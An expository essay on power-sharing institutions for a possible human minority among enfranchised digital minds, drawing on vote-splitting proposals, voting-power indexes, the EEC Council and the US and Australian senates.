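# Power-sharing, reserved seats and minority vetoes as models for a human minority among digital minds

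## How could humans become a political minority, and what has been proposed?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It might be an artificial intelligence or an emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask what a democracy should do if such minds gain political rights. Democracies have never had voters who can copy themselves quickly and cheaply. If every copy had a vote, humans could become a small minority in states they founded.

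Some constitutions reserve seats in parliament for members of a small minority. Others give the minority a veto over certain kinds of law, a fixed place in the cabinet, or a territory of its own to govern. A few of these arrangements have lasted more than a century, while others collapsed within a few years. The lessons for humans depend on how each arrangement worked and whether it would be fair and workable among digital persons, meaning digital minds with a claim to political standing.

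Nobody has shown that any computer system is conscious, or that a conscious one would be entitled to vote. The discussion of institutions here assumes that a legislature or court has already accepted both claims.

### How likely experts think it is

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, tried to quantify the assumption. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind more narrowly than the definition above, as one that is capable of subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

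The median respondent put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

For the political questions, Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created no later than 2040, and to forecast public opinion ten years after its creation. The median forecasts were that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist, 50% would want them to have basic protection from harm, and 30% would want them to have civil rights such as self-ownership. Fifty of the 67 respondents answered the civil rights question, and only a tenth of those expected majority support.

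Self-ownership falls well short of the right to vote, so support for enfranchisement would presumably be lower than 30%. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Taken at face value, though, the forecasts imply that digital minds would become numerous well before they could vote. Respondents expected the combined welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one, but expected only a minority of the public to support their rights after ten. For some years, humans would then be outnumbered, or nearly so, and still write the electoral law. A court ruling could shorten that period, since a court does not need the support of most citizens.

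### The copying problem

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that digital minds could reproduce much faster than humans. A human baby takes nine months to arrive and many more years to grow up, whereas a digital mind can have a fully grown copy as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Firms will keep building computers as long as the minds on them earn more than the machines cost, so the digital population could grow exponentially, or faster, until some other limit stops it. Digital minds also need little energy. In one of the paper's illustrations, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

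If copying continues until a digital worker earns only its running costs, wages for the same work fall to that level, which is too low for a human to live on. Humans would then depend on what they own and on what the state pays them.

Equal suffrage would give political control to the digital supermajority. According to Shulman and Bostrom, this would include control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. By then, humans would depend on both for their livelihood.

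A digital majority could in good conscience vote for a universal basic income too small to keep a human alive. If digital persons have as good a claim to the stipend as humans do, an equal payment to everyone has to shrink as the population grows, until it falls below what a human needs to survive and approaches what it takes to run a program. A payment meant to benefit everyone equally would be worse for humans, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day could run a digital mind for a year.

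Bostrom and Shulman later wrote, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had posed much the same choice in *Robot Rights Rule* (2015). If a sentient machine claims both the right to reproduce and the right to be represented, he asked, which should it lose, "the fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate"? In *Robots Need Civil Rights Too* (The Boston Globe, 2017), he imagined an AI that makes ten million versions of itself every second, and asked whether all of them should vote.

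Digital voters raise two problems, and a remedy for the first may not solve the second. The first is manufactured votes. A rich person with a million loyal copies could swing a close election while humans were still most of the electorate. The second is that humans could simply be outnumbered. Digital persons could make up 99% of voters even if they held every political opinion and none of them had been created to win an election.

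### Remedies that change who votes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any remedy by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same powers. They imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Such a society would very likely restrict births, perhaps by allocating permits by quota or requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

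The bond protects public funds much better than it protects the electorate, because self-supporting minds can post it, and so can a wealthy patron. A quota does limit the number of digital voters, but it has to be extremely tight. In *New in Draft*, a post introducing his paper *Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a limit of one duplication per mind per year. The population could still double every year and grow about a thousandfold in a decade. At that rate, one million digital citizens would become 256 million in eight years, close to the adult population of the United States. Even with slower growth, humans would eventually become the minority unless the digital growth rate stayed permanently at or below the human one.

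Schwitzgebel's more drastic option is to give AI persons humanlike reproductive lives, with humanlike costs and delays, though he concedes they might find this needlessly restrictive. Any limit would also have to be enforced, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that a society of digital minds would need the ability to monitor privately owned computers. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong forum discussion about democracy among emulated humans, one commenter doubted that licensing could end well, predicting either a huge class of unlicensed copies without rights or a brutally repressed illegal underworld. Bostrom and Shulman would allow the state to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains by making them. This makes sense as a deterrent, but it penalizes the copies for a crime committed by whoever made them.

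A second remedy is to limit voting power rather than reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom mention that whoever creates a duplicate might have to share its own voting power with the copy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion explained that everyone who has a vote today would keep one, and each act of copying would divide the copier's voting weight, so the total would never change. If copies start with the same political views as their original, the balance of opinion would shift only when somebody changes their mind.

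This is the most promising of the voting-rights remedies because it addresses both manufactured votes and humans being outnumbered, but it has three weak points.

- Weights dwindle. A mind at the end of ten successive even splits holds 1/1,024 of a vote, however different it has become from its ancestor and however little say it had in the splitting.
- Some new minds have no voting parent. A company that trains a mind from scratch has no vote to share, so the law must either give the newcomer a full vote, which reopens the loophole, or give it nothing.
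- The line between a copy and a child is blurred. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum that runs from exact duplicates, through stock models with some variation added, to infant AIs that blend the parameters of two parents.

The LessWrong commenter avoided a double standard by applying the vote split to copies "electronic or flesh". Human parents would then lose half a vote when a child comes of age, which does not happen now.

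A simpler proposal is to make new digital minds wait before they can vote. Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections. Eighteen years seems too long a wait for minds that are adults from the start, so Schwitzgebel considers seven, a typical wait for immigrants applying for citizenship. That would prevent last-minute duplication, including the variant in *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) in which one mind splits into a million voters and merges again afterwards. Anyone who plans ahead could still get around it, and he expects political chaos after a few election cycles. A million duplicates made the day before a census would also shift whatever the state distributes by population, even if none of them could vote for years.

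The speed of digital minds further complicates a seven-year wait for the vote. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. A mind running a thousand times faster would experience seven calendar years as seven thousand years without a vote. If the wait were seven years of experienced time instead, it would last less than three calendar days.

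The last idea of this kind is that perhaps a copy should gain political weight only as it diverges from its original, since it seems unfair for a million duplicates to have one opinion counted a million times. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion suggest rough versions of this. One would grant copies votes after a moderate period, on the theory that they will have diverged by then. Another would replace elections with a composite representative built from citizens' memories, with duplicate memories merged so that copying oneself adds nothing.

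Other commenters pointed out that a required percentage of divergence would be easy to game, because a maker could design copies that differ only in ways that don't matter to it. A million copies could differ in taste, accent and hobbies but share one unshakeable party loyalty. To prevent this, the state would have to measure divergence in political opinion itself. One participant objected that a government that dictates how copies must differ so that they vote differently has more or less dispensed with voting and set the policy itself. The measure would also be strange if applied to humans, since identical twins who agree about everything still have two votes.

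Another option is to give digital minds legal personality but no vote. The essay *Personhood for digital minds is good* defends market personhood, roughly the kind corporations have, because no tools yet exist to stop copied minds from carrying out "sybil attacks", in which one actor poses as many. This may be sensible while the status of digital minds is in doubt. As a permanent answer, it gives up the starting assumption, because it leaves most of the persons in a society without a vote.

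### What a joint democracy would need

The remedies so far adjust the standing of individual voters, but offer humans no protection as a group if digital persons become the majority anyway. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a good outcome for both sides is easy to describe, because digital minds would make the world so rich that humans could flourish on 0.01% of its resources. It is harder to find institutions that would keep such a bargain in force once humans are "outnumbered and outpaced". Apart from adjustments to votes and births, their main suggestion is a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold the bargain. They also worry that privileges for humans might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

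A more institutional outline comes from Finland. Kontio and Salmi (2024), in *Democracy and Artificial General Intelligence*, ask how humans could live alongside artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which they picture as autonomous machines that set their own goals. Most writers on the subject look for technical safeguards. Kontio and Salmi would rather make AGIs equal members of a shared society, with the same rights, limits and obligations as humans, so that they gain more from keeping its rules than from breaking them. They list five conditions:

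1. No AGI should be too powerful.
2. There must be a voting system for humans and AGIs.
3. There must be forums in which they can communicate.
4. AGIs should understand human values and ethics.
5. Legislation must define the relations between members of the society and the allocation of resources.

The list addresses a different danger from the copying problem. The first condition guards against a single dominant machine, and a billion modest ones would meet it. The second mentions a voting system without describing it, and Kontio and Salmi end by asking whether all the copies of an AI system would be eligible to vote. They observe that many democracies protect minorities that have few voters, but they do not say how that would work for humans. Their outline contains no reserved seats, veto or separate human chamber. None of the proposals described above is a scheme for sharing power between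 humans and digital persons.

### Voice, block and self-rule

Human groups have a well-developed model for sharing power, which the political scientist Arend Lijphart called consociation. He based it largely on the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland, where deeply divided populations had kept stable democracies. It has four elements. In joint government, leaders of all the significant groups share executive power, usually in a broad coalition. Under proportionality, groups receive parliamentary seats, civil service posts and public money roughly in line with their numbers. Group self-rule lets each community run its own affairs in matters such as schooling. A minority veto lets a group block or delay decisions that affect its vital interests.

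A minority may want different things from these elements. A voice lets its members speak, propose, bargain and find out early what is coming, though the majority can still ignore them. A block lets the minority stop a decision, either through a formal veto or through enough votes to deny the majority a required two-thirds. Self-rule lets it decide some subjects without having to persuade the majority.

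Humans could use a veto to stop a law that confiscated their property, but not to increase their stipend if prices rose, because a veto only preserves what already exists. Self-rule could cover human schools, hospitals or a territory where only humans vote, but it would not settle how much of a shared energy supply that territory receives. To influence that decision, humans would need representatives in the body that makes it, and probably allies.

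A minority's size affects the four elements unequally. In a strictly proportional parliament of 500 seats, a group with one voter in a thousand is entitled to half a seat. Proportionality serves a minority of 20 or 30% quite well, but it would give humans almost nothing if they were one voter in a thousand. To have influence, they would need a guaranteed share larger than their numbers justify, a veto, or self-rule.

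## When does a guaranteed share of seats give real power?

A constitution can give a group more seats than its share of the population would, as the US Constitution does for residents of small states in the Senate. The group's power depends on how many votes a law needs and how the other members vote. With a third of the seats, a group can block any law that needs more than two-thirds of the votes, but it may have no influence if a simple majority is enough and the other members vote together.

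### How many seats it takes to block a law

In a chamber of N seats where a law needs q votes, a bloc needs N − q + 1 seats to stop it. The other side then has at most q − 1 votes, one too few. In a chamber of 100 seats, the formula gives these figures:

| Votes a law needs | Seats that can block it | Outside votes the same bloc needs to pass a law of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 1 |
| 67 | 34 | 33 |
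| 75 | 26 | 49 |
| 91 | 10 | 81 |

The formula matches every blocking minority in CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, a table of the voting rules European governments used between 1958 and 2007. In 1958, a decision needed 12 of 17 votes, so 6 could block it. In 2007, it needed 255 of 345, so 91 could block it.

A guaranteed share of seats protects a group only if the voting threshold is high enough that laws can't pass without some of the group's votes. If humans held 34 of 100 seats and laws needed 67 votes, they could block any law by voting together. If the threshold fell to 60, they would still have 34 seats but could no longer block laws on their own. Burundi lowered its threshold in this way without changing its ethnic quotas.

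A blocking minority with no seats to spare is also fragile. With 34 human members and 66 digital ones, a single human defector gives the majority the 67th vote it needs to pass a law. A single human absence can also be enough if the rule requires two-thirds of the votes cast, because the 66 digital members are exactly two-thirds of the remaining 99 voters. If the rule requires 67 votes whatever the attendance, an absent human has the same effect as one who votes no.

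A very small group can block laws only if the threshold for passing them is very high. In a 100-seat chamber, ten members can block a law only if it needs at least 91 votes. Any other ten members could then block it too, so the chamber would probably pass very little. A veto that only a named group can trigger avoids this problem but has others.

### Counting the votes a bloc can decide

A group that cannot block a law alone may still have power, because others need its votes. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring this power by counting the combinations of other voters' yes and no votes in which a voter's own choice decides the outcome. The Banzhaf index is that count as a fraction of all possible combinations of the others' votes. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the idea back to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist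 who had published an equivalent measure in 1946.

Suppose three blocs hold 49, 26 and 25 seats, and a law needs 51 votes. Any two blocs can pass it, but none can pass it alone. The two smaller blocs can vote in four ways, and the largest bloc's vote decides the outcome in the two cases where they disagree. Each smaller bloc likewise decides the outcome when the other two disagree, so all three have an index of 1/2, although the largest has nearly twice as many seats as the smallest.

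Now suppose the two smaller blocs unite. Together they hold 51 seats and can pass or defeat any law by themselves. The 49-seat bloc's index falls from 1/2 to zero, even though it has not lost a seat.

The value of a small guaranteed share can change abruptly. If humans have 10 seats and two rival digital parties have 45 each, all three have equal power, because any two can form a majority. If one digital party grows to 51 seats, it has a majority on its own, and the humans' votes can no longer change the outcome.

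Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, worried about a similar problem. He expected each state's members of the House of Representatives to vote as a bloc, which he thought would give the large states too much power. Felsenthal and Machover recount that members divided more by party, region and economic interest than by state. A human minority would need digital persons to divide in a similar way, for instance over taxes or energy policy, and some of them would have to be willing to accept it as a partner.

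The Banzhaf index combines the power to stop a law and the power to get one passed in a single number. The sociologist James Coleman separated the two in 1971. He measured the power to stop a law by how often a given member could have stopped it, out of all the combinations of votes in which it passes. He measured the power to get a law passed by how often that member's support would have saved it, out of all the combinations in which it fails.

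For the blocs of 49, 26 and 25, the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it are both 1/2 when a law needs 51 votes. If a law needs 76, all three blocs must agree, so any bloc can stop it and each one's power to prevent action rises to 1. Each bloc's power to initiate action falls to 1/7, because seven of the eight possible combinations of votes defeat a law, and in only one of those seven could the bloc pass it by switching to yes. The higher threshold fully protects each bloc from new laws it opposes, but makes it much harder for any bloc to pass the laws it wants.

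### Luxembourg's vote in 1958

The best-known example of a vote without power comes from the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, its six member governments voted in a Council of Ministers. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Under the main weighted rule, a decision needed 12 of the 17 votes.

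Luxembourg could never change the outcome under that rule. Its single vote would matter only if the other countries in favor had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes.

Luxembourg had a large share of the votes for its size. It held about 6% of them, while the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* set its contribution to the general budget at 0.2%. The same problem arose under the treaty's separate scale for votes on the European Social Fund's budget. Luxembourg had 1 vote out of 100, and a decision needed 67, so its vote could change the result only if the other countries' votes in favour added up to exactly 66. Those countries had 32, 32, 20, 8 and 7 votes, and no combination of these numbers adds up to 66.

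*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that Luxembourg had some power in the Council before 1973, although many textbooks conclude that it had none. A proposal from the European Commission, the community's executive, needed only 12 votes to pass. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six countries also had to agree. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could supply the fourth.

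The weighted voting rules mattered less in practice than their text suggests. Many Council decisions required unanimity until the end of 1965, according to CVCE (2006). A French boycott then led to the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) describe the compromise as giving every member state a veto until the mid-1980s.

Luxembourg also had close allies. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* models a pact in which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settle their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Luxembourg's Banzhaf index rises from zero to 0.1875, the same as that of its two partners. Belgium and the Netherlands would each have had the same index if they had voted separately, so by this measure the pact would not have reduced their power. Before humans accept a share of seats, they should work out which decisions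 it would let them change, and whether an alliance would give them more power than a few extra seats would.

### The square-root rule and voters who are copies

Penrose asked how many votes each nation should have in a world assembly, assuming that its representatives would follow its majority opinion. He concluded that a nation's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters, so that citizens of large and small nations have equal power. A nation of 400 million would then have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million, although it has a hundred times as many people.

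A citizen's vote matters only if it decides the result within the nation and the nation's vote decides the result in the assembly. If n citizens vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that one vote breaks a tie within the nation is about √(2/(πn)). A citizen of a nation a hundred times larger therefore has a tenth of the influence on the national result. Giving the larger nation ten times the power in the assembly makes the two citizens' overall influence equal.

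Allocating votes by the square root of population would give humans more than their proportional share, but no power under majority rule against a united digital bloc. Suppose one delegation represented all humans and another represented a thousand times as many digital persons. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so humans would have roughly 3% of the votes instead of 0.1%. The digital delegation, voting together with the other 97%, would still decide every vote.

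Splitting the digital delegation would make alliances possible, but it would also shrink the human share. Four delegations, each representing a quarter of the digital population, would each get half the original delegation's weight, so together they would have twice as many votes as before. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who draws the boundaries between delegations.

A deeper problem is the assumption that people vote independently. If they did, individual differences would cancel out, and results in large electorates would almost always be very close in percentage terms. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this prediction against US presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000, several kinds of US legislative election, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998.

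Under the coin-toss model, the winning margin as a share of the vote should shrink in proportion to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters. For the presidential elections, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. Across all their data, Gelman and colleagues found an exponent of roughly −0.1, so large elections were only slightly closer than small ones. They attribute this to national, regional and local swings, which move many voters in the same direction.

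To check the explanation, they took presidential results by congressional district, removed the national swing and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states, which also removed the regional patterns. The best fit became −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's model predicts. The square-root rule works for voters who decide independently, unlike real voters.

Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair. Their data would fit a rule slightly more favorable to small groups, with weights proportional to population to the power 0.9, though they hesitate to recommend it. In the example with a thousand digital persons for every human, that rule would give humans about 0.2% of the votes, so they would lose nearly all of the gain from the square-root rule.

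Defenders of the older indexes reply that a constitution should not depend on current voting habits. Dennis Leech argues for counting every combination of votes equally because every voter is free to choose either side. Gelman and colleagues answer that a rule can treat voters equally without assuming that all combinations are equally likely. They think a general rule should at least fit the average election. Their objection seems decisive for a human minority, because the main danger is that the majority will vote together.

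Copies would make that danger much greater. If a million voters tossed coins and 2,000 identical copies always voted together, the margin among the million would typically be about 1,000 votes, so the copies would be on the winning side about 98% of the time. Real swings of opinion would make such a small bloc much less powerful, but copies that formed a majority of the electorate would win every vote.

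Agreement among copies also weakens the argument for giving them fewer votes per head. If n people each vote by tossing a coin, the winning margin is on the order of √n votes, which is one justification for giving their representative a weight of √n. If n copies all agree, the margin is n, so by the same logic their delegation should have votes in full proportion to their number. Humans who wanted copies to have less weight would have to argue instead that one opinion should not be counted many times.

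### The arguments for majority rule and for higher thresholds

The mathematician Kenneth May gave the classic argument for majority rule in 1952. He proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It always gives a result, even if that result is a tie. It treats all voters alike. It treats both options alike. If one voter in a tie switches sides, the side that voter joins wins.

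A supermajority rule treats all voters alike, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out, but it favors the existing law. When changing a law takes 67 votes out of 100, 34 votes are enough to keep it. Anyone who proposes a high threshold therefore has to explain why the existing law deserves that advantage.

Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor added an argument for majority rule from self-interest in 1969. If you don't know what proposals will come up or which side you will be on, majority rule gives you the best chance of getting your way. If you are one of three voters who each decide by coin toss, you agree with the outcome three-quarters of the time under majority rule and five-eighths of the time under unanimity.

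This result assumes that passing a harmful law is no worse than failing to pass a useful one, and that each voter is equally likely to be on either side. A permanent minority has reason to reject both assumptions. Humans facing a united digital majority would know in advance that they would be outvoted.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the economic case for higher thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They distinguished the losses that other people's decisions impose on you from the time and effort it takes to reach a decision. Under unanimity you can block any decision that would harm you, but the group may never agree. A supermajority rule is a compromise, and it makes most sense for decisions that could cause severe losses. For humans, these would include decisions to confiscate their property or end the payments they live on.

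Their argument starts from an existing distribution of rights and property, so it is most attractive to people who are content with what they have. If a minority is poor or badly treated under current law, a rule that makes the law hard to change protects the people who benefit from that law.

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule gives the worst-off minority more protection than any other rule. He compares rules by the worst outcome that a voter might be unable to overturn. As the required majority rises, a voter needs more allies to change a bad law, so more bad laws become impossible to remove.

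A higher threshold can even deprive a minority of power it already has. Suppose eight voters form groups of three, three and two, and each group votes together. If a law needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the smallest group is as useful an ally as the others. If it needs six, it passes only when both larger groups support it, and the smallest group can neither help one of them pass it nor block it. If it needs seven, the smallest group can block it, but so can each of the others.

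For humans with a quarter of the seats, the comparable mistake would be to demand a three-quarters threshold. In a chamber of 100, a measure would then need 75 votes, and a human bloc of 25 would be one seat short of blocking it. The bloc would have given up its chance to join a simple majority without gaining a veto.

McGann also thinks the instability of majority rule helps minorities. Suppose three parties of equal size are dividing a budget of 100, and two agree to take 50 each. The excluded party can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The party now left out can then make its own offer. Since no coalition is safe, parties have a reason to treat each other reasonably, and no party has to lose permanently.

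This is a good argument against supermajority rules in societies where coalitions change, but it fails if the majority never splits. If a single lineage of copies held 51 seats and always voted together, no human offer could break up the coalition. Whether humans should prefer majority rule or a higher threshold depends largely on how independently digital persons would vote, and the constitution would have to set the threshold before anyone knew that.

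A supermajority threshold protects any group large enough to block a law, not humans in particular. *When Should the Majority Rule?* counts supermajority rules for legislation among the institutions that protect the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights. A digital minority large enough to block could use the same rule to stop a law humans need.

### When the harm comes from doing nothing

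The power to block changes to a law protects its wording, but the law's effects can still change. Suppose the state pays every human 1,000 a month, and food, housing and energy cost 800. If digital persons bid up the price of energy and land so that those costs rise by 10% a year, the same goods will cost about 1,065 after three years, which is more than the stipend, even though nobody has voted to cut it.

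If humans held 34 of 100 seats and changing the payment required 67 votes, they could block any attempt to abolish it. To increase it, they would need 33 digital votes, compared with 17 under majority rule. Any 34 digital members could therefore block an increase and let rising prices reduce the payment's value, without proposing anything hostile to humans.

McGann's case against supermajorities rests partly on this kind of uncertainty. New technology can change what a law does in practice, and so can officials and judges who interpret it differently. A high threshold makes it harder for the legislature to correct either problem. Copying digital minds could change an economy quickly, so a settlement that seemed generous when humans accepted it might become inadequate within a few years.

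A minority's power then depends on what happens if the legislature fails to agree. Under the EEC treaty, if the Council had not adopted a budget by the start of the year, the community could spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. A minority that blocked a budget under such a rule could hold spending near the previous year's level, but that money would buy less if prices rose.

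Humans would be safer if the law automatically raised their stipend with the cost of the goods they need to live. Digital members would then need 67 votes to stop an increase, and the 34 human members could block them. A stipend set as a fixed share of total income would grow with the economy, but it might fall short if the price of food or land grew faster. Even a good formula can become outdated, for example if it leaves out something humans later come to need. To add it, humans would again need votes from digital members.

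## What does equal representation in a senate do for small states?

The United States, Switzerland and Australia all give small states or cantons far more weight in the upper house than they would have if seats were allocated by population. Each has done so for more than a century, so there is a long record of what a fixed share of seats does for the people who hold it.

### The bargain of 1787

Before 1789, each American state had one vote in Congress. When delegates met in Philadelphia in 1787 to design a stronger national government, the large states wanted seats in proportion to population, and some delegates from small states were ready to break up the union over it. In *The Great Compromise*, the historian Jack Rakove describes a debate that ranged from threats and bluffs to abstract appeals to justice.

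On 16 July they settled the matter by five states to four, with the Massachusetts delegation split. Seats in the House of Representatives would be allocated by population, with an enslaved person counting as three-fifths of a free one. All states would have equal representation in the Senate. As a concession to the large states, only the House could originate bills that raised money.

Two days earlier, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina had proposed a middle course, a senate of 36 members with seats ranging from one for Delaware to five for Virginia. According to James Madison's notes for *Saturday, July 14*, it failed by four states to six. Madison supported the proposal and doubted that equal votes would produce equal power. Each province of the Dutch Republic had one vote, he said, but Holland supplied about half the money and governed the other provinces. If digital persons did most of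 the work and paid most of the taxes, the state would depend on their cooperation however seats were distributed, so humans could be in the position of the smaller provinces.

The small states wanted a guarantee that nobody would undo the bargain later. Shortly before the delegates signed the Constitution, they added a clause to Article V, which governs amendments. Under that clause, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Almost anything else in the Constitution can be changed with the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

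The clause guarantees each state only an equal vote in the Senate. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* points out that an amendment could still change the number of senators, as long as every state had the same number. Read literally, the clause would also allow an amendment that moved most of the Senate's powers to the House, leaving the states with equal votes in a chamber that decided very little.

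### How unequal the Senate is

In 1790 Virginia, the largest state, had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, the smallest. In July 2025 California had 67 times as many as Wyoming (39.4 million compared with 589,000), according to Census Bureau estimates published by the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training (2026). On those figures, the 26 smallest states have 17.5% of the population and 52 of the 100 senators, while the nine largest have just over half the population and 18 senators.

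An even smaller share of the population could block most laws. Ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block the bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. The 21 smallest states have 42 senators and 11.2% of Americans.

The Constitution protects the seats but not the 60-vote threshold, which is a Senate rule. A party-line vote could abolish the threshold, as the Omaha public radio station KIOS explains in *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026). Trump was then pressing Republican senators to do so to pass a bill on voter identification. After the November 2026 elections, the choice passes to the Democrats, who will hold 56 seats from January, enough to override the rule but four short of 60. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, reports that they disagree about what to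 do. A small state's two seats are close to permanent, but a simple majority of senators could take away most of its power to block legislation at any time.

*The Value of a Vote* (Samuels and Snyder, 2001) compares malapportionment, the mismatch between districts' shares of seats and their shares of the population, in 78 countries. It measures the share of seats that would have to move between districts for the chamber to match the population, calculated by adding up the absolute mismatches for all districts and halving the total.

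In 2025, the 33 US states with below-average populations held 66% of Senate seats with 29.5% of the fifty states' population, so about 36% of the seats would have to move to larger states for representation to match population. Samuels and Snyder also calculated 36% for the US Senate a quarter of a century earlier, along with 49% for Argentina's upper house, 40% for Brazil's, 34% for Switzerland's and 30% for Australia's. Four other legislatures are worse than the US Senate on this measure, although the publisher of Lee and Oppenheimer's *Sizing Up the Senate* (1999) calls it the most malapportioned legislature in the democratic world.

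### Do small states get more money?

A senator who needs votes for a spending bill can offer money to other states, and the votes of small states cost less to win. Paying every resident $100 would cost about $59 million in Wyoming and $3.9 billion in California, and either payment could win two votes.

In *Representation and public policy* (1998), Frances Lee analyzed 350 observations of federal domestic spending by state and found that states with more senators per head tended to receive more money per head. The effect was clearest in programs that distribute money by a formula written into law, where senators can work out each state's share before they vote. Lee and Bruce Oppenheimer came to the same conclusion in *Sizing Up the Senate*, which covers programs that make up 56% of the federal budget.

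Other economists have produced larger estimates. Atlas and colleagues calculated in 1995 that unequal representation was worth $1,148 a year more to a Wyoming resident than to a Californian, about a third of federal spending per head in Wyoming in 1990. Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, studied four COVID-19 relief packages for state and local governments. Each additional senator or representative per million residents predicted an extra $670 of aid per head. Wyoming has almost four more per million than California, so it would receive about $2,500 more per head.

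In *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?*, Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa (2013) doubt that the Senate explains most of the pattern. The number of senators per head is two divided by the state's population, so anything else that makes government more expensive in small states will look like Senate influence. Many studies also compare each state with its own past. As a state's population grows, it has fewer senators per head. If federal budgets are slow to adjust, it also receives less money per head, even if no senator caused the drop.

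Larcinese and colleagues tested whether Senate representation brings states more federal money, using spending data from 1978 to 2002. They found a link when they compared states with their own past, but not when they compared states with one another. The link over time was particularly strong for payments such as pensions, which senators have little influence over. Once they separated population growth from population size, the small-state advantage shrank substantially, and they found some evidence of it only in defense spending. The five fastest-growing states lost between 1.3% and 5% of their federal money, on average, because budgets lagged behind their populations.

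Slow budgets can't easily explain the COVID result, because Congress wrote all four packages within about a year. One of them, the CARES Act of March 2020, guaranteed every state at least $1.25 billion from its Coronavirus Relief Fund, or more than $2,100 for each resident of Wyoming. Equal seats seem to bring small states extra money when Congress writes a new formula that must pass the Senate, but the larger estimates of their effect on the whole budget are probably too high.

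Humans could benefit in the same way. If they were one person in a thousand, paying each human a hundred times as much as each digital person would still cost only a tenth as much as paying all the digital people. Human senators would therefore be cheap allies for digital senators, as long as the digital senators disagreed among themselves and needed human votes.

### Small states seldom vote together

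Equal seats protect small states as a group only if small states want the same things. Madison thought they did not. In a speech of 30 June 1787, which *The Three-Fifths Clause Introduced* reprints, he argued that the main division of interests was between North and South, and came mostly from "their having or not having slaves".

Madison considered a different remedy, in which one house would represent only free inhabitants and the other would count enslaved people as if they were free. The North would have had the advantage in the first house and the South in the second. The plan would have entrenched the power of slaveholders, who would have cast the extra votes gained by counting enslaved people. But it would have protected each side in the conflict Madison saw, between North and South. The convention instead gave equal votes to Delaware and Virginia, which both allowed slavery, and to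 Connecticut and Pennsylvania, where it was dying out.

Small states are no more united today. In the Senate that met in January 2025, the 21 smallest states had 27 Republican senators and 15 members of the Democratic caucus. When Democrats blocked funding for immigration enforcement in early 2026, they acted as a party, and senators from Vermont and Wyoming took opposite sides. The extra weight given to small states also doesn't reach many people who might want protection. Larcinese and colleagues cite research that finds African Americans and Hispanics substantially under-represented in the Senate because so many live in large states.

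Australia adopted equal representation in its Senate in 1901. Each of the six original states now has 12 senators, although New South Wales has about 15 times as many people as Tasmania. The smaller colonies had insisted on a house that represented the states before they would join the federation, but senators soon organized by party. Labor senators pledge to vote as their caucus decides. When Fatima Payman, a Labor senator for Western Australia, voted against her party on Palestinian statehood in 2024, the party suspended her from the caucus and she left to sit as an independent. Senators also divided by party in 1975, when the opposition held up the Labor government's budget until the governor-general dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam.

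A small state can still do well when one of its senators holds a deciding vote. Jacqui Lambie, a Tasmanian senator who led her own small party, helped the Australian government pass its tax cuts in 2019. Later that year the government canceled about A$157 million that Tasmania owed for public housing. Lambie had this power because the chamber was closely divided. Most Tasmanian senators belong to the large parties and never have it.

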